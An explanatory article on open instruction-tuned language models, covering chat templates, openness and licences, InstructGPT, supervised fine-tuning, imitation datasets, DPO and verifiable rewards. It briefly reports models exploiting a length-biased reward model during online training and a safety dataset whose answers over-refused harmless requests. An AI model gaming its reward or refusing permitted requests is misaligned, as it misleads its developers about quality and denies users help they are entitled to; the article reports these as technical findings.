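# Open instruction-tuned language models and how well they follow requests

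## What is an open instruction-tuned model?

An open instruction-tuned model is a language model that does what a user's message asks and whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. Companies and researchers choose such models because they can run them on their own machines and adapt them with their own data. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT also do what a user asks, but most people can use them only through a service.

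Each of these models began as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Its developer then trained it further on requests and their answers to make it an instruction-tuned model.

### One prompt, two models

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compared two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, gave an explanation that began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

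GPT-3's output is a sensible continuation of the prompt, though it looks silly. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability should fall on "Paris". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has learned its probabilities largely from web pages, where a line like the moon-landing prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

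With some effort, a user can get a base model to answer requests. If the prompt opens with several requests, each followed by a good answer, another good answer becomes the likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) held a small competition in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening text for GPT-3. The winning text improved GPT-3's answers considerably, but further training improved them more.

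### The chat template and post-training

An instruction-tuned model still predicts one token after another, but its developer has trained it on conversations in a fixed format called the chat template. The template turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends and who wrote it. The system turn holds standing instructions, such as "answer only in German", usually from whoever built the application. The user turn holds the request, and the assistant turn holds the model's reply.

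The sample code on the download page for Amazon's Ergo, a model from December 2026, follows the usual steps. A programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The template converts the list into tokens and adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model continues from there, and after the extra training, the likely continuation is an answer.

Templates can also carry settings and tool declarations. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. In its sample conversation, the system turn names the model. A separate developer turn declares a weather tool and switches on thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer. The user asks about the weather in Bern, and the assistant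 turn contains some reasoning, a call to the tool and the final answer. The format allows that combination, but the released models do not yet produce it. Thinking mode is therefore a setting in the template, and the weights are the same with it on or off. If a conversation has no system message, the training template writes an empty system block so that no text from a user can end up in the system's place.

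Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the base model is finished. The model learns to imitate example answers and is rewarded for better ones. Ai2's *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks* (2024) describes a model that has had only its first training as lacking safety measures and unable to follow instructions effectively. Post-training uses far less data than that first training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and argued that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already has. The imitation stage of Apertus 1.5 was similarly small. Its smaller model, with 8 billion weights (or parameters), was trained on about 19 trillion tokens as a base model and then on roughly 159 billion tokens of supervised examples, under 1% as many.

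### Degrees of openness

"Open" can mean different things. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard in October, Lambert (2026) distinguished open-weight, fully open and proprietary models. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi or Qwen, releases the weights but may withhold everything else. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data and code. Lambert's examples include the research institute Ai2's Olmo, which he helped build. The developers of proprietary models, such as Claude and GPT, run the models themselves and let outsiders send requests. Some releases fall between these categories, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company publishes much of the data but not all.

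A proprietary model can change or vanish between two tests of how well it follows requests. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) mentions an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Downloaded weights don't change, so a researcher can repeat a test on exactly the same model. The researcher can also look inside the model or train it further. However, someone who is free to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

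Weights alone rarely explain why a model behaves as it does. James Landay, a director at Stanford HAI, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" because outsiders can't see what went into the model. When Xu and colleagues inspected a public safety dataset they planned to use to train Apertus, they found that some sample answers refused harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal, and others gave harmful help with dangerous ones. They had other models write new answers before training. If they had trained on the original answers, someone with only the finished weights could have noticed the refusals but would have had to guess where they came from.

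The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has an official definition of openness that few popular models meet. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This is slightly less than full openness in Lambert's sense, because a developer only has to describe data that it cannot share.

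Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. Less prominent models may do better. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code, a description that fits Apertus. In November 2024, Ai2 similarly noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. The definition may change, and in November 2026 the Open Source Initiative, which wrote it, held the first of several public discussions about its future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

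### Licences

The licence determines what people may legally do with downloaded weights, but a generous licence does not make a model fully open. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an approved open-source licence, but this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI. The table is based on Lambert's survey of current licence terms.

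| Terms | What they require | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Keep the licence notice; otherwise use, change, sell and share freely | DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 (MIT); Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) |
| Revenue threshold | Sign a separate agreement above a set revenue | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and MiniMax M3, all at $20 million |
| Branding | Display the model's name | Llama 4 ("Built with Llama"); Kimi K3, for very large products |
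| Use restrictions | Obey the developer's list of acceptable uses | Llama, Muse, MiniMax M3, Gemma 1 to 3 |

The last three rows are custom terms, and one licence can contain several of them. None of these custom licences counts as open source.

A license's details matter more than its label. The revenue clause in Kimi K3's license, which Willison reproduces, covers businesses that sell access to models as a service and have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. A company that took in $25 million last year would not be covered if it ran K3 only for its own staff. If it sold access to models, it would need an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3, even if K3 would bring in only a small share of that revenue.

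Licence terms also change between versions. Kimi K2 came with a lightly modified MIT licence that added only a branding rule. GLM-5.2 used plain MIT, but GLM-5.3, released two months later, requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. Google loosened its terms by moving Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Developers' own descriptions can also mislead. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as "fully open-weights", which is easy to misread as fully open. Ergo has its own licence, which *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, describes as generous but not open source. It is unclear how much force these custom terms have. Lambert notes that many have not been tested in court and that the branding rules have largely not been followed.

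### InstructGPT

The standard recipe for instruction tuning comes from InstructGPT, a proprietary model. OpenAI offered the model only as a service but published the method. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt, and a second model learned to predict their preferences from the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

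Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors compare outputs on prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen opening text to help it.

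Those large margins held up under the obvious checks. The test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. So did ratings from a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. The evidence has other limits. More than 96% of the training data was in English, the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and two contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time.

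The kind of request mattered too. Other groups had tuned models on academic tasks rephrased as instructions, such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

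### What following a request involves

An overall preference combines several qualities, and one can get worse while another improves. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases. According to OpenAI, the first stage of training alone reduced this to 8%, but the rate rose to 17% in the finished InstructGPT. The contractors still preferred the finished model overall.

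The request is the task the user wants done, and a constraint is a condition the answer must meet. In the moon-landing prompt, the task is to explain the landing to a young child, and "in a few sentences" is a constraint. A model could meet the constraint but fail the task by writing three sentences about volcanoes, or do the task but break the constraint by writing five clear pages on Apollo 11. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors record the two separately, with one yes-or-no question about whether the output attempted the right task and another about whether it satisfied an explicit constraint, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

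For many requests, the model must also follow standing instructions. If the system turn limits a model to cooking questions or to replies in German, the model still has to keep to that limit ten messages later, when the user has changed the subject and may never have seen the instruction.

The model should also decline requests, but only when there is reason to. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, and that the model would have to learn to refuse some instructions. A model that refuses too readily also fails its users, though less visibly. The InstructGPT project did not settle how to balance these risks. Its contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models.

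No single test covers all of this. A program can count paragraphs perfectly but can't check whether they are about the moon. A human or a language model comparing two answers will usually notice the wrong subject but may miscount the words. Testing standing instructions requires long conversations, and testing for over-refusal requires harmless requests that look suspicious. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller Apertus follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, but how much of this the result covers depends on the tests they ran.

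## How do example answers teach a model to follow requests?

Developers call the imitation stage of post-training supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They put requests and good answers into the chat template, then continue training the base model to predict only the assistant's part of these conversations.

### The training loss

Call the request x and the tokens of the example answer y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next in the example. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

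L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The tokens add 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 to the loss, for a total of 2.30. More than half of that comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. If training raised its probability to 0.5 and left the others unchanged, the loss would fall to 1.61.

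The sum leaves out the request's tokens. The model still takes them as input, since every probability depends on x, but it isn't trained to produce them. Programmers call this masking. *Let's Go Through Post-Training Step-By-Step* (Hersch, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "What is 2+2?" and an assistant who replies "4". The software labels each token of the question −100, a value the loss calculation ignores, so only the "4" counts toward the loss. Without a mask, the model would also learn to write users' questions, which is roughly what GPT-3 did with the moon-landing prompt.

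A low loss means that the model would probably have written the example answer, which is different from following the request well. Preferring a harmless synonym can add as much to the loss as preferring a wrong number, and the formula doesn't include any check that the answer meets the request's constraints. If a request asks for under 100 words and the example answer has 150, training makes the 150-word answer more likely.

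Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *LIMA* when choosing between saved versions of a model. They found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (about 2.15 in the example above), did not track the quality of the model's answers. They chose by hand instead, using 50 prompts kept out of training.

### The first datasets

Good example answers are expensive if people have to write them all. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write most of its own training data. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the collection, six by people and two by GPT-3, and it added new ones, then wrote inputs and answers for them. A filter removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones and tasks that a text model couldn't do, such as those involving images.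 This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the instances and found a correct and acceptable answer in only 58%. Training on them still raised GPT-3's score for word overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT. Before the training, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text without stopping. Much of the gain probably came from learning to attempt the task and then stop, which a model can learn even from an incorrect answer.

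The next step was to use a stronger model as the teacher. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reported that Alpaca behaved much like one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models and cost less than $600 to reproduce. Vicuna, which followed soon after, learned from about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Its developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

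Zhou and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, which they chose or wrote with care. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from an academic collection. The prompts varied, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

The resulting model, also called LIMA, had 65 billion parameters. Crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to an equally large version of Alpaca that was trained on 52 times as many examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

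Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If that is right, a small dataset should be enough for the later training.

### Imitating ChatGPT

After Alpaca and Vicuna, it seemed that anyone with a modest budget could copy a proprietary model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by making their own copies of ChatGPT. They trained base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens.

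Their main dataset was meant to cover everything people ask ChatGPT. It combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge.

At first the copies looked very good. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. The trends were the same when GPT-4 was the judge, though its ratings were slightly more favourable to ChatGPT.

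The benchmarks gave a very different picture. Training on the broad dataset brought no improvement in general knowledge, factual questions or coding, and sometimes made the models worse. The scores on Natural Questions show how much the choice of data mattered:

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions only | 22 | 27 |

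ChatGPT scored 31, which was 11 points higher than the larger LLaMA. Training on the narrow dataset cut that gap by 7 points, while training on the broad one widened it by 5.

The copies had impressed the crowd workers largely with their style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Training also raised the share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong.

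A crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss that. The researchers also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably, so the ratings did not cover one area where the copies had not improved.

More imitation data did little to raise the ratings, but a larger base model raised both ratings and benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on better base models. They had tested only SFT, with fairly simple ways of collecting data, and they acknowledged that a much larger and more varied dataset might work.

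*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) supports the warning about judges. It compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 maths examples. On school maths problems, the maths-trained model was far more accurate, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers more often, even though many of them were incorrect.

The broader claim that modest fine-tuning adds little or nothing to a model's abilities looks too strong for later datasets. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the supervised fine-tuning data from Ai2's Tülu 3, about 940,000 examples. The model's average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 50.3, and its score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 34.8 to 58.5.

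Those gains fit the result with the narrow dataset. Djuhera and colleagues count 36% of the Tülu examples as maths and 15% as coding, so the data gives the model direct practice in much of what the benchmarks test. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement is new ability rather than better use of what the base model had already learned.

### What a student copies from its teacher

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is a form of distillation. In the fullest form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers of proprietary models usually keep these probabilities hidden, so outsiders can train only on the text.

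A student model can copy things that its developer never wanted. Hersch trained a small Qwen model on the Alpaca data and found that it sometimes named OpenAI as its developer. He blames the data because OpenAI's models wrote the answers in it. But the web text used to train a base model may also contain such claims, so naming the wrong developer is weak evidence that anyone set out to copy a particular model.

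Xu and colleagues found the same fault in a multilingual dataset they wanted to use for Apertus. Some answers contained the name of EuroLLM, the model the data was originally for. They had several open-weight models rewrite the answers, with a system message that gave the model's name as Apertus.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some useful behavior. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text the more ChatGPT output they were trained on, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. They argued that imitation works well for a developer who already has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying people to write answers. By the same reasoning, a company whose only advantage is its fine-tuning data is easier to copy than one with a better base model.

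They also left unresolved whether open developers should be "stealing" from companies such as OpenAI in this way, and what legal action those companies could take. Technical methods existed at the time for detecting or slowing imitation, but their drawbacks were often too severe for practical use.

### Making examples that meet their constraints

Xu and colleagues used open-weight models as teachers for Apertus 1.5. They generated answers and threw out the ones that failed a check, rather than relying on the teachers to follow instructions correctly.

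A single request consists of an ordinary prompt with one or more constraints placed before or after it. "Suggest a weekend trip" might become "Suggest a weekend trip. Use fewer than 100 words and no commas." Models including Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 write the answers. Each constraint has a verifier that then checks the answer, and the answer must pass every check.

An LLM judge checks the remaining examples for incoherent answers, because a model can follow an instruction to avoid commas and still write nonsense. It also checks for constraints that contradict the prompt, such as a request for a detailed 500-word history in under 50 words. A program that only counts words would accept a 40-word answer to that request, and training on it would teach the model to ignore part of what the user asked for.

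The second kind of example teaches a model to keep following an instruction. The user's first message sets a constraint for the whole conversation, and the later messages are ordinary prompts that don't mention it. Xu and colleagues check whether the answers follow the original constraint and are coherent.

Many real instructions are too vague for a program to check. A user may ask for more detail whenever a certain subject comes up, or change a preference halfway through the conversation. For these cases, Xu and colleagues generated dialogues with a trap, an early detail or instruction that matters again later. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy while planning a party and ask for a dessert recipe four messages later. An assistant that suggests almond cake has triggered the trap.

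Language models fill three roles in producing each dialogue. A planner writes the user's questions, designs the trap and specifies how to detect a failure. A responder writes the assistant's replies. An evaluator then reads the whole dialogue, checks that the trap is present and that the assistant avoided it, and scores the quality. MiniMax-M2.5 plans and responds, while Qwen3-235B evaluates, so that no model evaluates its own output.

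Xu and colleagues generate four plans from each starting context and attempt each plan three times. They usually keep only the best successful dialogue, or the best two if they are eight turns long. The final 30,000 dialogues average three turns. Xu and colleagues report that this data helped with constraints vaguer than those in the standard tests. Long conversations are still rare in the full training data, where only about 30,000 of 3.7 million text examples have three or more turns.

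The 184,580 constraint examples, which include both single-turn and multi-turn conversations, make up about 5% of the text examples. Almost none of the single-turn ones include written-out reasoning. Xu and colleagues add reasoning only to prompts that an early version of the model fails eight times in a row, and that version solved 99% of the instruction-following prompts at least once.

They had good reason to be sparing, as a separate experiment showed. They trained models on the same conversations with and without reasoning from larger models. With thinking mode on, the models trained with reasoning scored 7 to 18 points higher on maths than the others did without thinking. But they scored 12 to 14 points lower on two instruction-following tests, IFEval, which uses constraints that a program can check, and Multi-IF, a related multi-turn test. The instruction-following scores were lower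 mainly because about a quarter of the reasoning fell into repetition and never reached an answer.

### Removing overlap with benchmarks

A model that has seen a test question in training may do well on it without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Developers therefore try to remove test questions from the training data, which is called decontamination. Xu and colleagues compared their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data with 595 benchmarks by looking for shared sequences of words. They then inspected the matches by hand, because a threshold that works for English can flag a lot of harmless non-English text.

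In one multilingual dataset, an estimated 71% of the 9,114 flagged examples were translated benchmark questions, based on a sample of 100. In another, the search removed 60,367 examples, over 17% of the total, but almost all of them were unrelated to any test. Across all the text sources, decontamination removed about 3% of the examples.

Xu and colleagues removed 13,455 examples, or 6.7%, from the instruction-following data. Most had wording similar to IFEval's instructions, which doesn't prove that they contained its test questions, and the researchers accepted that some were false alarms.

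Even with word matching, IFEval does not test Apertus on unfamiliar constraints, because some of the constraints that Xu and colleagues attached to their prompts came from IFEval itself. The search can remove a prompt that closely resembles a test question, but the model is still trained on the same kinds of constraint in other prompts. The smaller Apertus scored 80.2% on IFEval after SFT, before later training. This is good evidence that it learned those kinds of constraint, but weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

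### Is a small dataset enough?

LIMA suggests that 1,000 good examples can teach a model most of what it needs to follow requests, while Apertus uses millions. Researchers have tested more directly whether a small set is enough by training one copy of a base model on a large dataset and another on a small part of it.

One way to select examples is to divide the model's perplexity on the answer with the request by its perplexity without it. If these are 2 and 8, the ratio is 0.25, and the request makes the answer much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means that the request hardly helps, and the method favours these harder examples. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead favoured examples that lower this ratio for related requests when placed in the prompt.

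Han and Huang compared their method of selecting training examples with four others, using 10% of each of two datasets to train two base models. An LLM judge generally preferred the models trained on these small selections to those trained on the full datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B and the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, the model trained on Han and Huang's selection had more wins than losses against the model trained on the full dataset, a difference equal to 21.5% of the prompts. On IFEval, however, the models trained on the full datasets scored higher for all four combinations of dataset and base model.

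In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with the Tülu 3 data. They selected 50,000 of its 939,000 examples, about 5%, using nine methods, including random choice. Their own method beat the full dataset on the average of nine benchmarks at all three model sizes, but the IFEval results were less favourable. The table gives the scores from both studies, rounded to whole points.

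| Base model | Dataset | All examples | Best small selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 49 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WizardLM | 53 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 42 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | WizardLM | 51 | 48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Tülu 3 | 57 | 53 |
| Qwen3 4B | Tülu 3 | 72 | 74 |
| Qwen3 8B | Tülu 3 | 71 | 68 |

The full dataset did better in six of the seven cases, even though the last column gives the small datasets an advantage by showing the best of several selection methods for each case. The exception is the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, where three of the nine selections beat the full data by one to two points.

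Han and Huang suggest that following precise instructions depends more on training with enough different cases than on the quality of each answer. That is plausible, since a model that has rarely seen a rule about commas or capital letters has had little chance to learn it. But they trained every model for three passes over its data, so the models with the full dataset also had about ten times as many training steps. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more varied examples from the effect of more training.

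These results are compatible with LIMA's. Zhou and colleagues mostly asked which answer people preferred, and a small dataset also does well on that measure in the newer studies. It does worse when a program checks whether the answer kept to an exact limit. Developers can still safely make much smaller cuts than 90 or 95%. Djuhera and colleagues combined the better parts of the Tülu data and a similar collection, SmolTalk, into a dataset 14% smaller than Tülu's that matched or beat both on key benchmarks.

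## How do comparisons and automatic checks train a model further?

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, so the loss doesn't distinguish other answers that are almost as good from useless ones. A model also learns things from its training text that it shouldn't repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as fact half the time.

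Comparisons can fill some of the gaps left by earlier training. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. Both answers can also come from the model being trained, so it learns from its own mistakes.

### Reward models

The second model in OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe was a reward model, which learned to predict the contractors' preferences. A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a layer so that it takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

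Nobody has to decide what number an answer deserves. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model that turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person chose, so in the second case it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing.

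The language model is then trained to write answers with high rewards. However, a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a language model that pursued the reward alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT. Training maximises the average of

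r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the request and y is an answer from the model being trained. That model gives the whole answer a probability of π(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. PPO works, but the developer has to run several large models at once and generate new answers throughout, and training is often unstable.

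### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. They began with the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical.

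Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the best model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to give the higher-reward answer as the other. With β at 1, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

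r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels. Call the chosen answer y_c and the rejected one y_r. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

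L = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β ln[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

The model's own probabilities now replace the rewards, so a developer needs only pairs of answers and a frozen copy of the reference model.

This example follows one pair of answers, with β set to 0.1. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Later, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than under the reference model, which makes the answer about 7 times as likely. The rejected answer's log-probability is 3 nats lower, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. The difference, with each change multiplied by β, is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss is now 0.47.

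Training also changes the model less on pairs it already ranks correctly. The size of each update is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong ranking, which has fallen from 50% to 38% for this pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO in their tests on summarisation, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

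The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so training can make the chosen answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. For example, the loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one's by 6.

Many developers now use a version of DPO that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't dominate. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024) reports that this length-normalised version did better than ordinary DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues also found that it beat ordinary DPO when they tuned the settings for Apertus 1.5 on the previous 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The best of 60 ordinary DPO runs raised the average benchmark score by 4.1 points over SFT, while the best length-normalised run raised it by 5.5.

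### Offline and online DPO

DPO in its original form is offline, so the pairs are collected before training starts and never change. The answers often come from other models. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had several models, including its own SFT model, answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower ratings.

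Ai2 made some pairs specifically to teach constraints. It changed the constraint in a prompt, generated an answer to the changed prompt, and used that answer as the rejected one for the original prompt. For example, if the original prompt asked for under 100 words and the changed one asked for at least 300, the rejected answer might be excellent apart from its length.

Xu and colleagues had 24 models, with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters, answer every prompt. One of them, Qwen3-235B, also rated all the answers from 1 to 5. For each prompt, the best answer became the chosen one in a pair and the worst became the rejected one. The chosen answers averaged 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13. A very weak model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied 38% of the rejected answers. Pairs like these give a clear signal, but a model trained on them may learn little about the subtler mistakes that a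 decent model makes.

In online DPO, the model being trained writes the answers itself. The smaller Apertus writes 12 answers to each prompt in a batch, an LLM judge scores them, and the best and worst become a pair. The DPO loss has the same formula as before, but the model is updated after each batch, so new pairs come from its latest version.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online DPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real users' requests to ChatGPT, using the same reward model to rank the answers, and varied how often they replaced the model that wrote the answers with the latest version. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, after correcting for length. The original model had a win rate of 32%. Offline DPO raised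 it to 39%, and online DPO to 63%.

Updating the writer every ten steps gave 61%, so the answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. On maths problems, where a program checked the answers, even updating every 100 steps was enough. Generating answers is slow, and less frequent updates let a developer generate many of them in parallel. *Humanline* (2025) similarly summarises the wider literature as finding that online methods can reach better results but take more computing time and are less stable.

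Online training also gives the model more opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used gives long answers higher scores, and their models' answers to open-ended requests grew longer during training. To compensate, they used a length-adjusted reward to choose among the saved versions.

### Replacing the reward model with a program

In 2024, Ai2 introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a verifier. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the model's result with the known answer. For a request with constraints, it checks whether the answer meets them. A program can tell for certain whether an answer contains a comma, for example, while a reward model only estimates what people would prefer.

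This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. After SFT, models usually do. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested two such models on IFEval. The share of prompts the models answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts was over 20% higher than the share they answered correctly in a single attempt. The models could already write many of the compliant answers, and training had to make those answers more likely.

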